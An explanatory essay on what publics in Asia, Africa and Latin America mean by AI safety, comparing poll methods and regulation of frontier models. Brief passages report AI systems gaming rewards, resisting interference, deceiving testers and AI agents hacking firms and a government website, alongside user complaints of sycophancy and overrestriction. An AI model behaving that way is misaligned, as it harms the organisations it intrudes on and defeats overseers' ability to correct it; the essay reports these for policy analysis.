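# What people outside the West mean by AI safety, and whether their worries support oversight of frontier models

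## What specialists mean by AI safety, and why the public's meaning matters

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Its specialists work in universities, AI companies, think tanks and government institutes, and they study harms ranging from a biased hiring tool to a system that its operators can no longer stop. Most other people have met the phrase in the news, if at all, and may associate it with everyday harms such as a cloned voice on the telephone, a faked video of a politician or a job lost to software.

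Pollsters and politicians use the phrase "AI safety" with both specialists and the public. When a survey finds that most people in a country want AI to be safe, they may want the police to catch voice-cloning gangs, or they may want someone to test the most powerful models before release. Those wishes lead to different laws. People still disagree about whether the wish to stop scams helps or hinders the wish to test models, and much of the evidence now comes from Asia, Africa and Latin America.

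### The specialist senses

Even specialists disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from a broad definition, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Many researchers in the field would probably accept that definition if asked. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that these researchers often speak and act on a narrower one, in which AI safety deals with catastrophic risks from future systems and work on bias, misinformation or privacy is marginal.

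The narrower sense of AI safety centres on human control. The argument is that as AI systems become more capable, they also become better at pursuing a goal through long sequences of actions without supervision. Designers find it hard to specify a goal exactly, and researchers have documented trained systems that collected their reward in unintended ways or pursued the wrong goal in a new setting. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a capable system with a slightly wrong goal may gather resources and resist interference. This could end in loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop the system.

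This worry has led to much technical work. Developers train today's models partly on human judgements of their answers, which works because judging an answer is easier than writing one. That advantage disappears once the answers require knowledge the judges lack. One proposed remedy is debate, in which another system, often a copy of the model, argues against the model's answer, the model defends it, and a person who could not have assessed the answer alone decides which side won.

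Other specialists test models for dangerous abilities. A tester may ask a model for instructions to make a dangerous chemical, or check whether it pursues the same goal across many situations. In red-teaming, testers pose as malicious users and try to get past the model's safeguards. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, especially if the model can deceive its testers, so some researchers also study the computations inside the model.

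Specialists disagree about whether AI safety also covers social harms, such as demeaning portrayals of social groups, hate speech, leaks of private data, over-reliance on machines, growing inequality and the energy cost of training. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would include them all. They argue that a discipline's boundaries affect who counts as an expert and whose concerns reach a political discussion, so drawing them narrowly has practical drawbacks.

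Whether AI-enabled fraud counts as a safety problem depends on the definition. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as the property of a system that avoids causing unintended harm. On a strict reading, that leaves out a criminal who clones a daughter's voice to rob her parents, since the criminal intends the harm and the system does what its user asks. Bengio and colleagues (2026) wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with more than 100 experts and an advisory panel to which 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each named a member. The report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. Malfunctions include loss of control, and systemic risks include effects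 on jobs and human autonomy, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. A villager who names phone fraud as the danger of AI is therefore talking about AI safety as the 2026 report defines it, though perhaps not as the 2025 paper does.

Specialists were already arguing in 2023 about what AI safety should cover. In March of that year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risk, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. Researchers who work on present harms objected that the letter gave too much attention to speculative dangers. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes how the press divided the debate into two camps, "Ethics" and "Alignment", and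 argues that this division is a caricature. People on the Ethics side complained that existential risk drew money and regulators' attention away from people whom AI was already harming. People on the Alignment side disputed this, and compared working only on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Yet members of both camps supported many of the same policy proposals.

### An Indian list of risks

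The specialist sense has followers well beyond Europe and North America. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, include researchers from Beijing, Shanghai and Dubai, and write about the challenges of advanced AI systems. In India the Centre for the Study of Science, Technology and Policy, a think tank, has taken up deception by AI models as a problem for the Global South, in CSTEP's *Unpacking AI Deception and Its Implications for the Global South* (2026). ("Global South" is the usual name for the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, and "Global North" for the richer ones.)

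Other Indian groups approach AI safety differently. Tattle, a civic-technology group that works on digital safety, published an explainer on AI safety in December 2025, after it had begun building safety guardrails for AI. It defines AI safety broadly, as preventing or reducing the harms that AI poses to people and society. It then lists five risks that AI systems have already produced: hallucinations, meaning false or invented answers; impersonation and false images of real people; misinformation and hate speech; the disclosure of private information; and environmental damage, such as water scarcity around data centres. Tattle does not claim that the order reflects severity, and one group's list does not show what Indians in general fear.

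Loss of control is not among the five. It appears further down, where Tattle, drawing on Harding and Kirk-Giannini, describes the main trends in the field: safety engineering, tests for bias and other social harms, and planning for catastrophic risk, including AI that acts autonomously and resists human control. Tattle knows this specialist agenda well, but objects that most of the literature comes from the Global North and deals with English-language models and their English-speaking users, as if safety meant the same thing everywhere. It also points out that talk of aligning AI with "human values" skips the question of whose values, and who gets to decide. The Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi makes a similar argument in *Operationalising AI Safety*, which treats AI safety as a socio-technical field and gives weight to linguistic diversity and weak infrastructure.

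Tattle puts impersonation near the top of its list of concerns, but it calls for oversight of developers rather than labels and takedowns. It argues that more diverse training data will not remove the biases a model has already absorbed, and that making AI safe means monitoring and regulating the institutions that develop it. This demand grows out of everyday harms and is not specifically a call to regulate the most capable models.

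### Frontier models and their oversight

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the model can do many kinds of task, whereas older systems did one. A model that qualifies this year may not qualify next year, so lawmakers need a firmer definition and usually base it on numbers, such as the amount of computation used in training or the developer's revenue.

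Frontier-model oversight means rules for the developers of these models, such as outside testing before release, reports of serious incidents, or a power to halt risky training. A duty to label deepfakes (images, video or sound made or altered by AI to show something that did not happen) is a different kind of rule, even when one company must obey both.

The European Union has the strongest current powers of this kind. Developers of the most advanced models must tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, when they know they are developing one, and must assess and reduce the large-scale risks it poses. Those risks include loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, access a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures and impose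 fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The Commission has already begun to use them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, how many safety incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials were assessing the replies by 6 December and that formal investigations could open within the month. The incidents involved AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, which had hacked four firms, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

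American states have chosen a lighter model. Under California's SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers commit to stricter rules. New York opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must register by 1 January 2027, publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

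South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and officials called its safety duties for frontier AI a world first. According to *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, an overview for ZDNet Korea (김, 2026), those duties cover only systems that meet all three of these conditions: their training used at least 10²⁶ computing operations, they use state-of-the-art technology, and they threaten broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights. In January the government believed that no model in the world met these conditions, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). The law also requires clear disclosure on AI-made content that people could mistake for real. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year.

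### Two rival claims

South Korea thus has both kinds of rule in one statute, as does the EU, where deepfake labelling rules and the Commission's powers over advanced models took effect on the same day. People who study public opinion on AI interpret such cases in opposite ways.

According to one claim, public worry about near-term harms gives governments a mandate that also covers frontier models. Near-term harms are those AI already causes, such as fraud, false information or a wrong answer that someone acts on. Somebody whose uncle lost his savings to a cloned voice has learned that companies release powerful tools without enough care, and may want the state to supervise those companies in general, without distinguishing a voice generator from a frontier model. Politicians can then pass one broad law. Recent events support this claim because they have weakened the division between present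 harms and future catastrophes. Ziosi and colleagues note that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, dangers that used to be hypothetical. Australia's government said that OpenAI had told it in September that an AI agent had broken into a government website. The government has since announced plans for independent evaluations, compulsory incident reports and a dedicated regulator, as 김 describes.

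The rival claim is that near-term worries lead to rules on scams and labels but leave frontier developers alone. Voters who fear impersonation can get a labelling duty, a police unit or a faster takedown procedure, and a government that provides these has answered their complaint. Testing a frontier model before release would not have stopped the call to the uncle, or at least not visibly. Because legislators have limited time and ministries have limited staff, attention to one risk reduces attention to another, an effect known as crowding out. South Korea offers some support for this claim. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* says that transparency is likely to be the most immediate compliance issue for foreign companies under the law, while at first no model fell under its frontier clause. In 2023, critics of the pause letter feared that talk of extinction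 would draw effort away from present harms, and some advocates of frontier rules now fear the reverse.

A law that contains both kinds of rule doesn't show which of these claims is right, because legislators may have written the frontier clause on expert advice, regardless of the public's worries. Better evidence would show whether people who fear scams also support testing and incident reports, whether drawing attention to one danger in an experiment lowers concern about another, and what governments did after widespread public anger about deepfakes. The answers may differ between countries.

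It is also not obvious that governments in poorer countries should care about frontier models, and some writers have tried to persuade them. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) make the case in the title of their paper, *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, argue that spending on safety supports long-term development in emerging economies. The fact that they wrote these papers suggests they did not expect local worries alone to persuade governments.

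### The countries behind the word "non-Western"

The surveys and interviews relevant to the dispute come mainly from India and China, and the rest come from Africa, Latin America and other parts of Asia. "Non-Western" is a poor name for this group because its countries differ so much. Japan is rich, with an aging population that mostly shares one language, while Nigeria is much poorer, with a young population that speaks hundreds of languages. India has a large technology industry, but hundreds of millions of its people rarely or never go online. China develops its own advanced models, and its government controls what the press may say about them, which affects what people have heard and perhaps what they tell pollsters.

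Countries outside the West are alike mainly in their position in the AI safety debate. Specialists in Europe and North America wrote much of its vocabulary, and people elsewhere have had less say in it. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports the argument Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, made when she helped launch the network in New Delhi in February 2026. She said that AI systems were spreading through critical sectors of the Global South while its organisations remained underrepresented. Grouping these countries together helps show that gap, but it is no reason to expect people in Lagos and Tokyo to fear the same things, and an average over all these countries would mean little.

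The countries also differ in what their governments could do with public support. Few have a frontier developer on their own soil, so most would have to set conditions on access to their markets. South Korea already does some of this by requiring a foreign AI company without a Korean office to appoint a local representative if it passes any one of several thresholds, such as a million average daily users in the country. Australia intends to place its safety duties on any frontier company that wants to do business there. Countries with smaller or poorer markets have less bargaining power, even when public support is strong.

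## Who is asked, and how the method changes the answer

Most claims about what Indians, Kenyans or Brazilians fear from AI come from opinion polls. A pollster decides whom to count as the public, finds a way to reach some of those people, asks them a question in a language they speak, and adjusts the answers so that the sample resembles the country. Careful pollsters who make different choices at these steps can publish conflicting results, as two did within one week in September 2026. The Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, reported that people in 37 countries had mixed feelings about AI and were pessimistic about its effects on jobs and inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Five days later the polling company Gallup reported that optimism outweighed concern, also across 37 countries (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism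 Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*).

### Finding the respondents

Pew interviews Indians in person, which is slow and expensive but reaches people without a phone or internet connection. For its spring 2025 survey, it divided India by region and by urban and rural areas, then drew 350 villages and city wards at random, according to Pew Research Center's *Country-Specific Methodology* (2025). In each household, a computer picked one adult at random, and interviewers tried up to three times to reach that person. They completed 3,545 interviews in 12 languages.

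This is a probability sample, meaning that nearly every adult had a known chance of selection, though Pew Research Center left out five north-eastern states, two island territories and any place that bad weather or insecurity made inaccessible. Knowing the chances of selection lets statisticians test whether a difference between groups is larger than luck would produce, as Pew explains in an account of an earlier Indian survey.

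The sample is also less precise than its size suggests. Neighbours in one village tend to resemble each other, so ten interviews there give less information than ten interviews in ten villages. Pew also interviewed extra people in mostly Muslim subdistricts and then gave their answers less weight, which further reduces precision. It puts the combined effect, called the design effect, at 3.2, so the 3,545 interviews are about as precise as a simple random sample of 3,545 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 1,108 people. For a result near 50%, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,108), or 2.9 percentage points, which matches Pew's published margin.

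An online panel is a pool of internet users who have signed up to answer surveys, usually for small rewards. In September and October 2025, the polling company Ipsos surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of 21 countries for Google. In India it used its own panels, its partners' panels and river sampling, which means recruiting people through links and adverts while they are doing something else online. These methods are quick and cheap, but the respondents choose themselves, and nobody knows what chance any particular adult had of taking part.

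People who choose to answer a survey about AI may differ from those who don't. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies, and found them more familiar with generative AI than the general public. The researchers suspected that Prolific's members know more about technology than most people, and that the words "Generative AI" in the invitation's title attracted enthusiasts.

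Pollsters try to correct such a sample by weighting it. If people over 50 make up 10% of the sample but 25% of the country, each of their answers counts two and a half times. Public First, a research firm, weighted its poll of 1,132 online Indians by age, gender, state and education, and said that people who are not online were missing. Weighting cannot supply their answers, so a sixty-year-old woman who answers web surveys represents women her age who have never used the web. Video Volunteers' *Rural India Is Ready For AI, But Is AI?* (2026) describes rural women who mostly depend on a shared household phone and so have little control over when they go online. Few of them are likely to join a survey panel.

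Self-selection is a bigger problem for online surveys than the internet itself. Most members of Pew's American panel answer online, but Pew recruits them from randomly chosen home addresses. Refusals and dropouts still bring the cumulative response rate down to 3%, and Pew has to weight its answers too.

Other researchers study people who already use AI. *Behind India's ChatGPT Conversations* (2025) analyses 238 unedited prompts from English-speaking professionals in Indian cities, and Anthropic has interviewed users of its Claude models. Such work can show what people do with AI and what goes wrong for them in more detail than a multiple-choice question can. But it leaves out everyone who distrusts AI too much to use it, so its percentages apply only to users.

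### What Pew found in India

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports Pew's survey results for 25 countries. Interviewers explained that AI learns tasks people normally do, such as recognising speech or pictures, then asked how much the person had heard or read about it. In India, fewer than half of adults said they had heard anything (14% a lot, 32% a little), while 35% said they had heard nothing at all and 19% did not answer.

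Some people who don't know what AI is may still have used it. Telecom Live's *The AI tracker* (2025) summarises a survey in five Indian states in which most of the marginalised young people surveyed did not know what AI was, although they often chatted with AI tools on their phones.

Pew also asked how the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel. In India 19% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, 39% felt both equally, and 26% gave no answer. The gap between 19% and 16% is within the margin of error for that difference, which is about 3.5 points.

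About 74% of Indian adults stated a feeling about AI, but only 46% had said they had heard of it. At least 28% therefore gave a feeling without having reported any knowledge of the subject, presumably in reaction to the interviewer's one-sentence definition or to new technology in general. People can have sensible feelings about machines that learn human tasks, but a policymaker can learn little from these answers about public views on deepfakes or loss of control.

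The 26% of Indians who gave no answer affect India's place in the rankings. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) put India, at 19% concerned, beside South Korea, at 16%, as the least worried countries. But only 1% of South Koreans gave no answer, and 61% said they were equally concerned and excited. Among Indians who did answer, the share who were mainly concerned rises from 19% to 26%, with 22% mainly excited and 53% equally both. India would still rank among the less worried countries on that basis.

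The quarter who gave no answer probably differ from those who did. In India, people aged 50 and over were less likely than those under 35 to say how much they had heard about AI. In many other countries, older people were more worried and less likely to state a feeling, so the published level of concern may be somewhat too low. The share who give no answer also depends on the question. Only 6% of the same Indian sample had no opinion on whether to trust India to regulate AI.

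### Why the online figures are higher

In Google's Ipsos survey, 39% of Indians said they knew a lot about AI tools, 33% some, 22% a little and 6% nothing. Pew had asked what people had heard, while Ipsos asked what they knew. That change should have lowered the Indian figure, because knowing a lot is a larger claim than having heard a lot. In the United States, 47% told Pew they had heard a lot, while 8% told Ipsos they knew a lot. In Japan, the figures were 53% and 4%. Wording could explain India's rise from 14% to 39% only if Indians are much readier than Americans and Japanese to call themselves knowledgeable. Some Indians must also have learned about AI in the six months between the surveys, but the sample is the most likely main cause.

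veda.ng cites an industry estimate of 958 million active internet users in India, about two-thirds of the population. If two-thirds of adults are online, and 39% of them know a lot about AI compared with 2% of other adults, the national figure would be about 27%, still nearly twice Pew's. If these assumptions are roughly right, internet access alone doesn't explain the gap, and people on survey panels also differ from ordinary internet users.

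Google also paid for a face-to-face survey in India, with very different results. *75% of Indians desire a daily growth collaborator* (Khosla and Gupta, 2025) reports that interviewers from the research company Kantar visited randomly chosen households in 18 cities between November 2024 and January 2025. They spoke only to people aged 18 to 44 from better-off households, who should be among India's most frequent users of AI. Even so, 60% were not familiar with AI and 31% had tried a generative AI tool. In the online survey about nine months later, 83% of Indian respondents had used generative AI in the past year. Usage grew quickly in 2025, but that growth seems unlikely to explain most of the gap.

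Researchers can combine online panels with offline interviews. For *Generative AI Adoption Tracker*, Garimella (2026) surveyed 1,795 Indians, including about 600 rural people whom interviewers reached offline to correct the online panel's urban and educated slant. Garimella still calls the results upper-bound estimates of how many Indians use generative AI.

### Room for mixed feelings

For the 2026 edition of its AI Monitor, an annual survey of attitudes to AI, Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,000 people in India online, all from the highest class in a system that Indian marketers use to rank households by education and possessions. Nearly 80% said AI excited them and 63% said it made them nervous. Ipsos calls them "affluent Indian online consumers". In Ipsos' *71% Indians Say AI's Societal Benefits Outweigh Environmental Costs* (2026), Suresh Ramalingam, the head of its Indian business, says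 the views reflect a higher social class and lean urban.

The exact percentages, 79% and 63%, add up to more than 100 because respondents could report both feelings. At least 42% of the sample therefore felt excited and nervous at once. Pew asked people to weigh one feeling against the other but let them answer "equally", and 53% of the Indians who stated a feeling chose that answer. The surveys reached very different people, but mixed feelings were common in both.

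Google's survey had no middle answer. In India 31% were excited, 38% mostly excited but somewhat concerned, 22% mostly concerned but somewhat excited, and 9% concerned. A journalist could accurately report that 69% leaned towards excitement, or that 69% had at least some concern. By contrast, Childlight's *Young Indians embrace AI innovation but want more safeguards for children* (2026) reports a poll of over 400 internet users aged 18 to 24 that did offer a middle answer. Asked whether AI was good, harmful or both, 58% chose both, 38% mainly good and 2% mainly harmful.

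Wording changes American results too, but it does not reverse them. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five American surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in each, although many people took a middle answer when they could. Pew Research Center (2026) found 52% of Americans mainly concerned and 9% mainly excited in June. It swapped the order of those two answers between respondents so that neither gained from coming first. In India, by contrast, concern and excitement were about level in Pew's survey, while excitement was far ahead in Google's. The method therefore matters more when reading an Indian poll than an American one.

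The survey method also matters when comparing one year with another. In 2025, 65% of Indians were excited and 66% nervous, according to Ipsos' *Trust and transparency emerge key cornerstones of AI usage among Indians* (2025). The rise to 79% excited a year later may be real, but Ipsos has not always interviewed Indians in the same way. In a 50-market survey in 2024, it used online panels almost everywhere but a mixed method in India. A technical note for another Ipsos survey, published by Agency Reporter, describes an Indian sample of about 1,800 face-to-face and 400 online interviews. If the 2025 Monitor used a similar mix, part of the rise comes from replacing people interviewed face-to-face with affluent internet users. Pew interviewed Indians face-to-face in both 2025 and 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *India and Pakistan*, so changes between its surveys are easier to interpret.

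### A threat to society

The technology advisory firm Forrester surveyed about 1,500 people in India's large cities in 2025, and 45% said AI posed a serious threat to society. The figure was 36% in Australia and 28% in Singapore, according to Outlook Business' *High Awareness, Higher Anxiety*. The respondents were online adults in metropolitan areas, according to CIO&Leader's *Forrester Research Reveals India Leads Asia Pacific in AI Trust and Adoption*, so they were probably more like the people Ipsos interviewed than the villagers Pew interviewed.

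The wording of the questions explains much of the difference between 45% in Forrester's survey and 19% in Pew's. Pew asked which feeling was stronger when people thought about AI in daily life. Forrester asked about danger to society, and someone who enjoys using a chatbot can still think it dangerous for the country. A person can also call AI a threat without saying that the danger outweighs the benefits. The two articles on Forrester's survey, one about fear and the other about trust, are both accurate.

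Vasupradha Srinivasan, a Forrester analyst, attributed the worry to a partial understanding of how AI works. The survey only partly fits that explanation, since the belief that AI is biased was stronger among people who knew more about it. Pew found that in many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited about it. Knowing more about AI may therefore make people worry more about a particular fault while feeling more positive about AI in general.

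### Pew's figures beyond India

Pew asked the same questions face-to-face in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Indonesia and Brazil. The table gives the results as percentages of all adults, with the United States for comparison.

| Country | Interviews | Heard a lot | Heard a little | Heard nothing | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Gave no feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
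| India | 3,545 | 14 | 32 | 35 | 19 | 39 | 16 | 26 |
| Kenya | 1,049 | 12 | 36 | 49 | 31 | 43 | 17 | 10 |
| Nigeria | 1,037 | 17 | 44 | 32 | 24 | 36 | 20 | 20 |
| South Africa | 1,570 | 30 | 31 | 34 | 30 | 42 | 18 | 10 |
| Indonesia | 1,022 | 18 | 36 | 43 | 32 | 49 | 14 | 5 |
| Brazil | 1,053 | 22 | 47 | 30 | 48 | 37 | 10 | 5 |
| United States | 5,023 | 47 | 48 | 5 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 1 |

As in India, people in Kenya and Indonesia said how they felt about AI even when they had barely heard of it. In Kenya, 49% had heard nothing about AI, but only 10% declined to say how it made them feel, and the results in Indonesia were similar. The samples also have gaps, because Pew left out three Nigerian states due to insecurity and interviewed only in English and Swahili in Kenya.

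Brazilians were about as concerned as Americans, with a two-point difference well within the Brazilian margin of error of 4.4 points. Yet Americans were more than twice as likely to have heard a lot about AI, so greater awareness cannot be the only source of worry. Gallup's researchers use the term "Paradox of the Worried West" for the tendency of rich countries with many daily AI users to be more fearful (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Brazil is an exception to that pattern in Pew's 2025 data.

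Brazilians and Americans no longer look alike in Google's online survey, where 61% of Brazilians leaned towards excitement, compared with 33% of Americans and 80% of Nigerians. But Ipsos recruited the national samples differently. The Americans came from its KnowledgePanel, whose members it chooses by randomly sampling home addresses, while the Brazilians and Nigerians came from panels that people choose to join. A ranking of countries from such a survey partly reflects how Ipsos found its respondents.

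### What "Indians are optimistic about AI" can mean

Headlines about Indians' trust in AI are common. IANS's *85 pc Indian consumers trust AI, optimistic about its future* (June 2026) reported that 85% of Indian consumers expressed strong trust in AI. The claim is well supported for Indians who live in cities, have money and answer surveys online. Ipsos found such people far more excited than nervous about AI, and Google's survey found Indians more excited than Americans, Britons or Germans.

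The claim goes beyond the evidence if it is meant to cover all Indian adults. In spring 2025, more than a third of them told Pew they had heard nothing about AI. Among those who stated a feeling, the largest group was equally concerned and excited. More Indians have surely heard of AI since then, so Pew's awareness figures are probably too low for late 2026, but we can't infer from that how people who have newly heard of AI will feel about it.

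People who are optimistic about AI can also fear it and want companies regulated. Most of Ipsos's affluent respondents were both nervous and excited. In the same survey, 83% wanted companies to be legally required to disclose when their products and services use AI.

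## The harms people name in Asia, Africa and Latin America

When people tell pollsters that AI makes them nervous, researchers can find out what worries them by asking an open question and sorting the answers afterwards, or by listing dangers and counting how many people agree with each. Open answers show what comes to mind without help. Lists usually bring higher numbers, because people recognise dangers they would not have thought to mention.

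Loss of control is the central harm in specialist work on AI safety, and how often people raise it seems to depend heavily on the research method. In the largest set of open interviews, about one person in fifteen raised it or something close to it. Six months later, pollsters in 15 countries reported it among people's most common fears about AI.

### What Claude users said in their own words

In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with an account on its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed about AI. Within a week, 80,508 people from 159 countries had taken part, using 70 languages. A version of Claude conducted the interviews. Anthropic had earlier tested this interviewer on 1,250 professionals, including scientists and creative workers.

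According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the interviewer asked everyone the same core questions and chose follow-ups to suit the answers. It first asked what AI would do for the person if they could wave a magic wand, and then whether AI had ever taken a step towards that wish. It asked only afterwards whether AI could develop in ways that would go against the person's vision or values.

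Anthropic then used Claude again to sort the interviews by the concerns people raised. One interview could count under several concerns, so the shares below add up to more than 100%. People raised 2.3 concerns on average, and about 11% raised none.

| Concern | Share of interviews (%) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | 26.7 | False answers, invented citations, time spent checking |
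| Jobs and the economy | 22.3 | Unemployment, stagnant wages, inequality |
| Autonomy and agency | 21.9 | AI deciding without oversight, people becoming passive, pressure to use AI |
| Cognitive atrophy | 16.3 | Loss of skills, students who skip the learning |
| Governance | 14.7 | Gaps in the law, unclear liability, weak democratic oversight |
| Misinformation | 13.6 | Deepfakes, propaganda, loss of shared facts |
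| Surveillance and privacy | 13.1 | Mass surveillance, misuse of personal data |
| Malicious use | 13.0 | Scams, fraud, hacking, weapons |
| Meaning and creativity | 11.7 | Human purpose and creative work losing their value |
| Overrestriction | 11.7 | Safety filters that block legitimate uses |
| Wellbeing and dependency | 11.2 | Loneliness, compulsive use |
| Sycophancy | 10.8 | AI agreeing too readily, feeding delusions |
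| Existential risk | 6.7 | Uncontrollable or misaligned AI, human extinction |

Bias and discrimination came up in 5% of interviews. Environmental costs reached 4%, and harm to democracy and harm to children 3% each.

Many of these are complaints from people who use AI. A Brazilian employee had to take photographs to convince a chatbot that it was wrong. A South Korean got excellent grades by memorising a chatbot's answers, and felt ashamed. Across whole interviews, not just replies to the question about concerns, 37% of people described unreliability as a harm, and 79% of those had experienced it themselves. Losing work to AI came up in 18% of interviews, but only 4% of all interviewees had seen it happen first-hand.

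Unreliability was the most common concern and often came up alongside other worries, but worry about jobs and the economy predicted whether someone felt positive about AI overall better than any other concern did.

The interviews with Claude users have no separate heading for impersonation. Deepfakes fall under misinformation, and scams and fraud fall under malicious use. Together these headings cover at most 26.6% of interviews, and they also include propaganda, cyberattacks and bioweapons, so the share of people who raised impersonation must be lower, probably much lower. Claude users are a poor group for studying this worry, and the Indian evidence on scams and deepfakes is more direct.

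At the bottom of the table, fewer people mentioned uncontrollable AI than complained that AI was too restricted. The order might well be different in the population as a whole, because people who use a chatbot every day run into its safety filters and most other people don't. A politician who took this result as a sign that the public wants looser rules could therefore be wrong.

### A company interviewing its own customers

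Like any study of AI users, this one leaves out people who avoid AI, and its participants had chosen to talk about the technology. Anthropic called the project a new form of social science. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Anthropic Claude Users Reveal AI Hallucinations as their Top Concern* reports that Divy Thakkar, a researcher at Anthropic's competitor Google DeepMind, was sceptical because of possible selection bias and limits in the survey's design.

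Anthropic also sells the product that asked the questions and sorted the answers. ThePrint's *US-based Anthropic PBC conducts the largest-ever AI study* notes that the interviewer asked about hopes first, which may have kept people focused on them. Some people may have held back criticism because they were talking to a chatbot, while others may have spoken more freely than they would to a human stranger. It is hard to say which happened more often.

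Anthropic acknowledges that its respondents were active users and that the order of the questions may have encouraged positive answers. It still published results that reflect badly on its industry, including that unreliability was the most common concern and that more than one in ten respondents complained of flattery. The percentages are useful for comparing concerns or regions among people who use the same product.

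The sample also leans towards the West, with about 49,000 of the interviews coming from Europe, North America and Oceania. Roughly 10,000 came from East Asia, 8,000 from Latin America and the Caribbean, 5,000 from South Asia, 3,000 from Southeast Asia and 2,000 from sub-Saharan Africa. Anthropic does not offer Claude in mainland China, so the East Asian interviews mostly come from places such as Japan and South Korea.

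### Fewer fears in poorer regions

Unreliability, jobs and autonomy were the most common concerns in virtually every region. Regions differed more in their less common worries and in how many people had any worry. Anthropic also rated the mood of each interview from 1 to 7 and counted 5 or more as positive. Worldwide, 67% were positive. The company calls the remaining third negative, though on this scale that third should include neutral interviews.

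| Region | Interviews (approx.) | Raised jobs and the economy (%) | Not positive about AI (%) | What stands out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2,000 | 18.2 | 24.2 | 18% raised no concern |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 8,000 | 18.5 | 26.3 | Fewer abstract worries, such as governance |
| Southeast Asia | 3,000 | 19.3 | 28.3 | Fewer abstract worries, such as governance |
| South Asia | 5,000 | 21.5 | 30.8 | 17% raised no concern |
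| East Asia | 10,000 | 21.9 | 34.5 | Cognitive atrophy 18%, surveillance and privacy 7% |
| North America | 23,000 | 24.6 | 34.5 | Governance 18% |
| Western Europe | 15,000 | 22.5 | 35.6 | Surveillance and privacy 17% |

Even if these were random samples of Claude users, chance could move the African figure for jobs by about 1.7 points in either direction. The 6.4-point gap between Africa and North America is too large to be due to chance, but the small differences among Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia could be. South Asians were almost as likely as Western Europeans to mention jobs, so the idea that poorer regions don't worry about work doesn't fit South Asia well.

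People in Africa, South and Southeast Asia and Latin America raised existential risk, misinformation and governance less often than people elsewhere. Governance, the category closest to a wish for oversight, came up in 18% of interviews in North America, 19% in Oceania and 15% worldwide. It was lowest in East Asia, at 12%. Fewer people in the poorer regions complain about missing rules unprompted, but they may still want rules when asked, as most of the affluent Indians in Ipsos's survey did.

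Anthropic offers several reasons for the more cheerful mood in poorer countries. Its users there may be unusually enthusiastic early adopters. People in emerging economies tend to see new technology as a way to get ahead, and losing a job to AI feels remote where it has not yet entered daily work. A Ugandan entrepreneur told the interviewer that funding was very hard to get from Africa, and that building technology that works was probably the only way into the market. The threat this person described was being shut out of the market, which AI could help them avoid.

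Other researchers have found similar optimism among people who were not recruited through a chatbot. Anna Barford, Anthony Mugeere and Giulia Occhini surveyed young adults in ten countries in Africa and South Asia and found them generally more hopeful than their Western peers about what AI could do for their work and social lives (allAfrica, 2026). In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, adults with positive feelings about AI outnumbered those with negative ones (Chalfant, 2026).

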